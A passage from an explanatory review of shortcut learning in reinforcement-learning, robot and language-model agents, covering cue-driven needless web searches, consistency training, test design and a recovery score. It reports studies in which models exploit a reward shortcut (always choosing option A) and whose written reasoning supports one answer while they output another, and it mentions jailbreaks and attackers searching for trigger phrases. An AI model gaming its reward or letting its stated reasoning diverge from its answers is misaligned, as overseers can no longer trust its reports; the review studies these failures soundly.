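In another experiment, a program cut objects out of the recorded images and pasted them into each other's scenes. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the physical robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. These scores measure whether the robot went for the right object, but the paper doesn't report how often the robot completed the task.

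All three changes keep the original goals, because the correct response to each instruction stays the same. Xing and colleagues haven't tested them on the full OXE collection, and they don't know which cues policies trained on OXE use.

### Needless web searches

In the experiments where an irrelevant tag led agents to search the web for help with maths problems, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This reinforcement-learning algorithm samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, where web search helps, and half were mathematical, where running Python code helps.

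In each training run, one cue appeared with every factual question and no maths question. The cues used across runs included a label imitating an entry in a web index, a tag containing the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. None of them indicates whether a question needs a search.

Yang and colleagues start from a standard measure of group risk. It sorts examples into groups by their correct label and their spurious attribute, and compares the error rate of the worst group with the average:

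$$\Delta_{\text{spurious}}=R_{\max}-R_{\text{avg}}$$

If a model is wrong on 5% of all examples but 40% of the worst group, the gap is 35 percentage points. This measure can miss a needless search, because an agent may search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. The experiments therefore measure the choice of tool. For a question $x_c$, a cue $a$ and an unnecessary tool $T_s$, the effect of the cue is

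$$\Delta\text{Tool}=\hat\pi(T_s\mid x_c,a)-\hat\pi(T_s\mid x_c)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the observed rate of using the tool. This is an intervention test, since only the cue changes. The table shows the results on two sets of maths problems, DeepMath and the easier GSM8K.

| Cue | Problems | Search rate without cue | Search rate with cue | Effect of cue after training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
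| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.0 points |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.0 points |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 0.2 points |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1 points |
| Answer-format instruction | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0 points |
| Answer-format instruction | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3 points |

The shortcut also sometimes coincided with lower accuracy. The agent trained with the answer-format instruction solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems when the instruction was absent and 81.6% when it was present. An agent trained without any cue solved 89.2% either way.

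### Changing the questions or the reward

Yang and colleagues tried to weaken the shortcut by varying the share of training questions with the answer-format instruction that were factual. When all of them were factual, the instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 percentage points. The effect was 12.1 points when 90% were factual and 11.7 when 80% were. It disappeared at 70%, and was about 2 points or less at 60% and 50%.

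This form of decorrelation preserves the task because the questions, answers and reward stay the same. The shortcut largely vanished even though a correlation remained, whereas in the earlier Pong calculation some reliance on the paddle persisted until the link was broken in every case. But each result comes from a single run of 30 training steps with one cue, and longer training might teach the agent to use weaker correlations.

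Yang and colleagues also swapped the cues by adding text associated with programming, such as a Python notebook header, to the factual questions. This raised searches by at most 3.5 points. Swapping cues also leaves the task unchanged, but it works as a repair only if the designer controls the cue's wording.

The penalty in the table's last column changes the reward. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent loses 0.5 for every call that wasn't:

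$$r=r_{\text{task}}-0.5\,n_{\text{unnecessary}}$$

A correct answer earns 1, so a correct answer after two needless searches earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with no searches. This changes what counts as success. One could argue that the designer always wanted the agent to search only when necessary, and that the original reward was therefore a poor description of the task, as it was in Kangaroo.

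The penalty nearly eliminated cue-driven searches and mostly preserved accuracy on maths problems. However, the published results with the penalty cover only maths problems, where searching is never the right choice, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would score just as well on this measure. A test on factual questions would show whether the agent still searches when it needs to.

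None of the repairs changed the prompt. In tests without the cue, search rates were below 3%, so deleting a known cue before the agent reads the question would prevent most of the needless searches. The agent would still associate the cue with searching.

### Shuffled answers and irrelevant text

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) studied a closer parallel to the moved coin in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used GRPO to train language models on multiple-choice maths questions where the correct answer was always option A. The reward was always correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. These models answer single questions and don't use tools.

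After the biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time on new questions with shuffled options and got about 26% right. The same model got about 67% right when trained on shuffled options. Some larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy after the biased training. Other models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning but still chose A.

Mishra and colleagues then continued training the biased models for 200 steps on shuffled options, which changes the environment without changing the task. The table shows how often a model's reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose the wrong option, as judged by another language model.

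| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with A always correct | Then retrained on shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

The repair worked for Qwen2.5-3B but only partly for the other two. It was even less reliable on 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test not used in training. Two of the three retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A about 84% of the time, while models trained only on shuffled maths options did so 24% to 32% of the time. Fifty questions is a small sample, but the difference is large.

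This experiment comes close to comparing retrained policies that had a known shortcut with policies trained without it, which the Atari research did not do. It also suggests that a repair can work on the training task but leave the shortcut in place elsewhere.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an agent that acts over many steps. They trained it in one text environment and tested it in others, including online shopping, household tasks and a box-pushing puzzle. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant text to the observations, without targeting a particular cue. In the household environment, for example, the agent might read that a monitor was showing a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same, so this is a form of domain randomisation for text.

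For agents that had first trained on example episodes, the added text raised total success in the unfamiliar environments by 6% to 33% relative to ordinary training. For agents without that preparation, the published success rates imply gains of 20% to 30%, although the paper reports 33% to 43%. Their success on the box-pushing puzzle fell slightly. These results suggest that varying the text during training helps preserve general ability, but they can't show that it removes any specific shortcut.

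### Why a text cue is harder to delete

The parts of a game have rough equivalents in the other two settings.

| In a game | For a robot | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One arrangement of objects, background and camera | One question or task, with its wording and tools |
| Observation | Camera images and an instruction | The prompt, tool results and the agent's own earlier text |
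| Input that a designer could prune | A background or object, if a program can isolate it | A tag or sentence, if someone can identify it |
| Change that breaks a correlation | Filming the same object with both cameras | Adding the tag to both kinds of question |

Textual cues are harder to remove than Pong's opponent, which can be deleted from a list of objects in a single edit, because they can appear in many wordings and places. A filter that deletes one exact tag will miss a paraphrase. The interface can also act as a cue. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) notes that agents trained on expert recordings can fail after small changes to the interface.

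Some cues cannot simply be deleted. The instruction to put the final answer between markers triggered needless searches, but the agent needs it to know what format to use. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the cue was the position of the correct answer, so there was no separate text to delete.

Language models also carry over associations from earlier training, unlike an Atari network that starts from random weights and has no prior association between orange paint and danger. Words like "reference" appear in many contexts in that earlier training, which may be why search-related cues had much larger effects than programming-related cues.

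Once a model has read a cue, information about it spreads through the network. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, demonstrated this with prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, resisted the suggestion 49% of the time. Replacing its internal activations with those from the same question without the suggestion raised this to 65% when done at one layer and 86% when done at every layer. Some of the remaining failures may have occurred because the model could still refer back to the suggestion while writing its answer.

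Consistency training tries to make this change permanent by training the model to respond to a prompt that contains a cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue. This is similar to learning an invariant representation. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions on two language models, again with multiple-choice questions. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but also less likely, by about the same amount, to follow correct ones.

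The improvement depended on where the suggestion appeared. During training, every suggestion came before the question. In one comparison of suggestions that had been about equally influential before training, one method removed 82% of the harmful effect when the suggestion came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them. Training with suggestions in several places helped with late suggestions, but in one of the two models it halved the benefit for early ones.

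Gupta and colleagues also examined a small group of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. Before training, these heads had carried the suggestion to the answer. After training, resetting them to the values they had when no suggestion was present corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the suggestion's influence, but what remained still passed mostly through the same heads.

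Gupta and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning with suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Those models still performed well when the suggestion was right. Consistency training rewards ignoring every suggestion, but this training gave the models an incentive to learn when a suggestion was correct.

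## Why a repair can fail or pass unverified

If every suggestion in Qian Wang and colleagues' experiment had been right, a model that copied suggestions would have received as much reward as one that solved every problem. Training would not have favoured the rule the designer wanted, and testing on more questions of the same kind would not have shown which rule a model had learned.

### Two rules with the same return

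Suppose an agent sees a coloured sign and must turn left at a circle and right at a square. A correct turn earns a reward of 1 and a wrong turn earns 0. In training, every circle is red and every square is blue. One policy chooses its turn by the sign's shape and another by its colour.

| Sign | Share of training | Reward for following shape | Reward for following colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 50% | 1 | 1 |
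| Blue square | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Red square | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Both policies have an average training return of 1. Let $D$ be the training data. The hypothesis that reward depends on shape and the hypothesis that it depends on colour predict $D$ equally well, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{shape}\mid D)}{P(\text{colour}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{shape})}{P(D\mid\text{colour})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{shape})}{P(\text{colour})}=\frac{P(\text{shape})}{P(\text{colour})}$$

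A million more episodes of the same kind would not change these odds. Alavi (2026) points out in *Peel, Don't Whack* that the same holds for image classifiers, because two causal models can produce identical training data and still disagree on every group of images with a reversed cue.

The rule a network learns then depends on the network and on any earlier training. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several robot policies on the same demonstrations of two tasks. Each task had its own camera viewpoint, so a policy could identify the task from either the instruction or the image. When the researchers swapped the viewpoints, $\pi_0$ attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials, while a smaller policy, SmolVLA, never did.

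A blue circle would distinguish the two rules, but only if one appears. If one episode in 1,000 contains a mismatched sign, a run of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none. Features probably agree perfectly less often outside games, and when they sometimes disagree, enough data can separate them. Yang and colleagues trained language-model agents that largely stopped following their cue once 30% of the cases contradicted it.

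### When few levels hide the answer

Training on too few levels can also leave the right behaviour undetermined. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. With enough training, the robot reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so relying on the map earns the most reward during training. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would be better in a new zoo.

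The map always shows where the otters are, so the task is fully observed. But a robot that can't read a new map reliably is in much the same position as one that can't see the map. Ghosh and colleagues describe this with a probability distribution $P(\mathcal M\mid D)$ over all the decision processes $\mathcal M$ that are consistent with the training data. They treat each test episode as a random draw from this distribution, and the agent can't observe which process it is in. The expected return is

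$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal M\sim P(\mathcal M\mid D)}\big[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\big]$$

They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, which is a partially observed Markov decision process where the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost 1 point for each wrong guess and had to guess again, until a correct guess ended the episode. A deep Q-network learned to give one fixed answer to each picture. When it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated that answer at every step.

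Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent assigns a probability of 0.64 to a picture being a shirt and 0.36 to it being a coat. If it always guesses "shirt" and has 20 attempts, it makes $0.36\times20=7.2$ wrong guesses on average. If it switches to "coat" after one failure, it averages 0.36 wrong guesses. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with each label's chance of being chosen proportional to the square root of its probability. This gives an average of 0.96 wrong guesses if there is no limit on attempts.

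This suggests that a policy can sometimes do well without knowing which of two goals is right. An agent in CoinRun could collect the coin wherever it is, then continue to the end only if the level isn't over. But hedging needs feedback during the episode, so it wouldn't help with the coloured signs if the first turn ended the episode.

Ghosh and colleagues also propose LEEP, which trains four PPO policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. With 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and equally well in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the Maze game, PPO's return on new levels fell during training until it was below the untrained policy's. LEEP avoided this. However, like mutual distillation, LEEP can't break a correlation that holds in every training level.

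### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Even when researchers know which cue is spurious and break its link with the right answer, other cues may remain. To test this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built an image set called UrbanCars (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023). A classifier labels each car as an urban type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fireplug or a cow. Both cues match in 90.25% of the images, exactly one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

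Li and colleagues report that, in images with two shortcuts, methods for removing one often increased reliance on the other. Alavi later found an example on the same images. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that a first classifier got wrong, eliminated the accuracy loss from unusual backgrounds but increased the loss from unusual objects to 16.4 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered the overall accuracy of a common network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images to reduce its reliance on texture gained 52 points on cartons, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark.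 But the test set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the 12-point difference is six pictures, and this network lost less overall accuracy than the ordinary one.

Errors can increase without the network relying more on the remaining cue. In Alavi's linear model, each cue adds to the evidence for the correct answer when it matches that answer and subtracts from it when it doesn't. The classifier is right if the total is positive. The table uses invented values of 2 for the car, 3 for the background and 4 for the object.

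| Mismatched cue | No repair | Background no longer used | Neither cue used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | $2-3+4=3$ | $2+4=6$ | 2 |
| Object | $2+3-4=1$ | $2-4=-2$ | 2 |
| Both | $2-3-4=-5$ | $2-4=-2$ | 2 |

Removing the background causes the classifier to get cars with mismatched objects wrong. The object's weight stays at 4, but the background no longer offsets it. The worst case still improves, from −5 to −2. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, but it can lower the accuracy of other groups.

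Alavi tested the prediction on photographs of birds in which the background and a watermark both predicted the type of bird. Breaking the link between the background and the type of bird lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Breaking the watermark's link instead lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with only the background link broken, to 85.8% with only the watermark link broken, and to 98.2% with both broken.

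The effect was much larger in pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues. After Alavi broke the link between four of the cues and the labels, accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the other cues were misleading, so the network had not learned to ignore those cues.

The evidence from reinforcement-learning policies is less direct. In River Raid, agents that couldn't see the riverbanks apparently learned the river's course instead. Korkmaz found that adversarially trained policies were sensitive along different directions than ordinary ones. Neither experiment measured a policy's reliance on a second known cue before and after repairing its reliance on a first, and no published study of reinforcement-learning policies seems to have done so.

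### How many combinations to test

If an environment has ten cues that can each take two values, a researcher can test each change on its own with ten variants. Testing every pair of changes takes another 45 variants, and there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations in all, including the original. A policy can pass all ten single-change tests and still fail when two cues change together, as might happen with the timer and the background in Sonic.

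In Alavi's experiment with eight cues, one test changed a single cue at a time and counted changed predictions. In three of five training runs, it detected none of the cues, because the other seven outweighed the altered one. A test that measured how far the network's output moved towards the other answer found all eight. The equivalent for a policy is to measure changes in action probabilities as well as in the score.

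Researchers may not need to test every combination. In a smaller experiment with four cues, Alavi could predict accuracy under combined changes almost perfectly by adding up the effects of single changes. Whether effects add up this way in a game is unknown. Researchers could also test random combinations. If a policy fails whenever two particular cues are both reversed, it fails in a quarter of all combinations, and testing 16 random ones has a 1% chance of missing the problem. A failure that requires all ten reversals would be much harder to find this way.

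All these tests cover only the cues the researcher listed. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that passing them shows that a model avoids known shortcuts but doesn't show that it uses meaningful features.

### Edits that change too much or too little

A repair can also fail because the edited training data are wrong. Alavi simulated this by pasting in a bird of the other type while keeping the original label. When the repair covered only the background, making 5% of the edits faulty this way lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The faulty edits weren't task-preserving, so they taught the network to rely less on the bird and more on the watermark.

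An edit can also make the opposite mistake and leave the cue in place. When Alavi used an image generator to make the edits, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy reached 78.9% with generated edits and 98.0% with exact ones. Such mistakes are easier to avoid in a game with editable code than in robot videos or text.

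### What a drop in score means

A trained policy may do badly on a variant because it relies on a shortcut, because the variant is harder, or because the images are unfamiliar. Blüml and colleagues' comparison with human players helps rule out added difficulty. Recording what the policy does when it fails at the task can help distinguish reliance on a shortcut from unfamiliarity with the images.

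Gerigk and colleagues did this by counting attempts at the wrong task separately from successes. With the viewpoints swapped, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 0% of trials and SmolVLA in 10%. $\pi_0$ almost always reached for the wrong bowl, but SmolVLA never did, so SmolVLA must have failed for some other reason. The success rates alone don't show this difference.

The repair, task scrubbing, trains the visual part of the network to stop a classifier from identifying the task. It raised $\pi_0$'s success rate to 48% and eliminated its attempts at the wrong task. It also raised SmolVLA's success rate to 73%, although SmolVLA had made no such attempts. An improvement on a variant therefore doesn't show that the repair removed a shortcut. After the repair, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features, so the policies had kept the information but relied on it less.

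### A recovery score

It also helps to compare the repaired policy with a new policy trained from scratch on the variant, which shows how much of the lost performance is recoverable. A recovery score, which isn't a standard measure in this field, expresses the comparison as a ratio:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{V_{\text{repaired}}-V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{old}}}$$

Each $V$ is a policy's average score on the variant. Suppose the old policy scores 20 in the original game and 4 on the variant. A new policy trained on the variant scores 16 there, and the repaired policy scores 13. The recovery is $(13-4)/(16-4)=0.75$. Of the 16 points that the old policy lost, the repair regained 9, and another 3 seem to be recoverable. The last 4 may be missing because the variant is harder than the original game or because the new policy had too little training.

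If the new policy scored only 5, most of the drop would probably come from difficulty. The denominator would be 1, so small differences between training runs could change the result completely. The score is useful only when the new policy clearly outperforms the old one on the variant.

The measured recovery also depends on how long the new network used for comparison was trained. In the Hero mode that starts at level 5, Farebrother and colleagues raised the average score from 82 to 497 by fine-tuning. The recovery is 0.31 relative to a new network trained for 50 million frames and 0.08 relative to one trained for 100 million. Recovery can also exceed 1. In Freeway with faster traffic, it was nearly 5 relative to a new network trained for 50 million frames.

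### Keeping the test separate from the repair

A policy can have a recovery of 1 and still rely on the shortcut. In the earlier Pong calculation, continued training with a frozen paddle did not change how much the policy relied on the paddle. The table shows the errors when the paddle moves in other ways after this training. Recovery here is the reduction in error divided by the reduction that a new policy achieves.

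| Policy | Original game | Paddle frozen (used for repair) | Paddle independent of ball (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.008 | 0.644 | 1.280 |
| Repaired with frozen paddle | 0.614 | 0.038 | 0.675 |
| New policy trained on the variant | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Recovery | | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The repaired policy and the new one are indistinguishable on the variant used for the repair. The held-out variant reveals the difference because it changes the same cue in a different way. More games with a frozen paddle would not have helped. The problem could be even harder to detect in a neural network, which could learn to follow the ball when the paddle is still and the paddle when it moves.

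A test used to choose between repairs cannot reliably verify the chosen one, because that repair's score will tend to be too high. Suppose ten versions of a repair are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 7.7 points too high on average. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of task scrubbing for each policy partly by the policy's success with swapped cues, so their results may be somewhat optimistic. They acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to set the strength from the original conditions alone. Alavi's method for guaranteeing a maximum error rate likewise requires data that were not used to find the shortcuts.

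Delfosse and colleagues propose an evaluation protocol for JAXtari that records a policy's score in the original game, its score on each modification and the change between them. To evaluate a repair, researchers would need these figures for the old, repaired and new policies. They would use some variants for training, others for choosing between repairs and a third group for the final test. They would also need several training runs. For a robot policy called $\pi_{0.5}$, task scrubbing worked in two of three runs, but in the third the policy still attempted the wrong task about 90% of the time.

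The score in the original environment matters because a repair can reduce accuracy while removing the shortcut, as the earlier Pong calculation showed, or make the policy forget useful behaviour. In another simulator, Gerigk and colleagues paired each task with a background colour. Task scrubbing raised one policy's success rate with swapped backgrounds from 0% to 45% but lowered its success rate with the original backgrounds from 95% to 50%. The gap shrank from 95 points to 5, but half of that reduction came from worse performance with the original backgrounds.

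### Covering only the changes expected in use

A designer might reply that a policy only has to handle the conditions it will meet. If a robot arm always works under the same fixed camera, its policy can use the camera angle without harm. Alavi's model also supports a partial repair when the relevant feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. If the car in the earlier table counted for 3.5 instead of 2, removing the object alone would be enough, because a mismatched background would still leave a total of $3.5-3=0.5$.

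This reply is sound if the designer can describe the conditions of use and test the policy on a random sample of them. For example, 300 independent trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The sample has to include the combinations of changes that occur in use, and the conditions have to stay the same afterwards. The designer can then claim that the policy works under those conditions, but not that it has stopped relying on the cue.

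The argument is weaker when other people choose the inputs. Users can phrase a request to a language-model agent in ways the test did not sample, and an attacker can look for a phrase that triggers the old behaviour. The policy's own actions can also lead it into situations missing from the test, as when ice pushes an agent off its usual route in the Frozen T-Maze. If someone moves the robot's camera, the earlier trials are no longer good evidence of how often the arm will fail.
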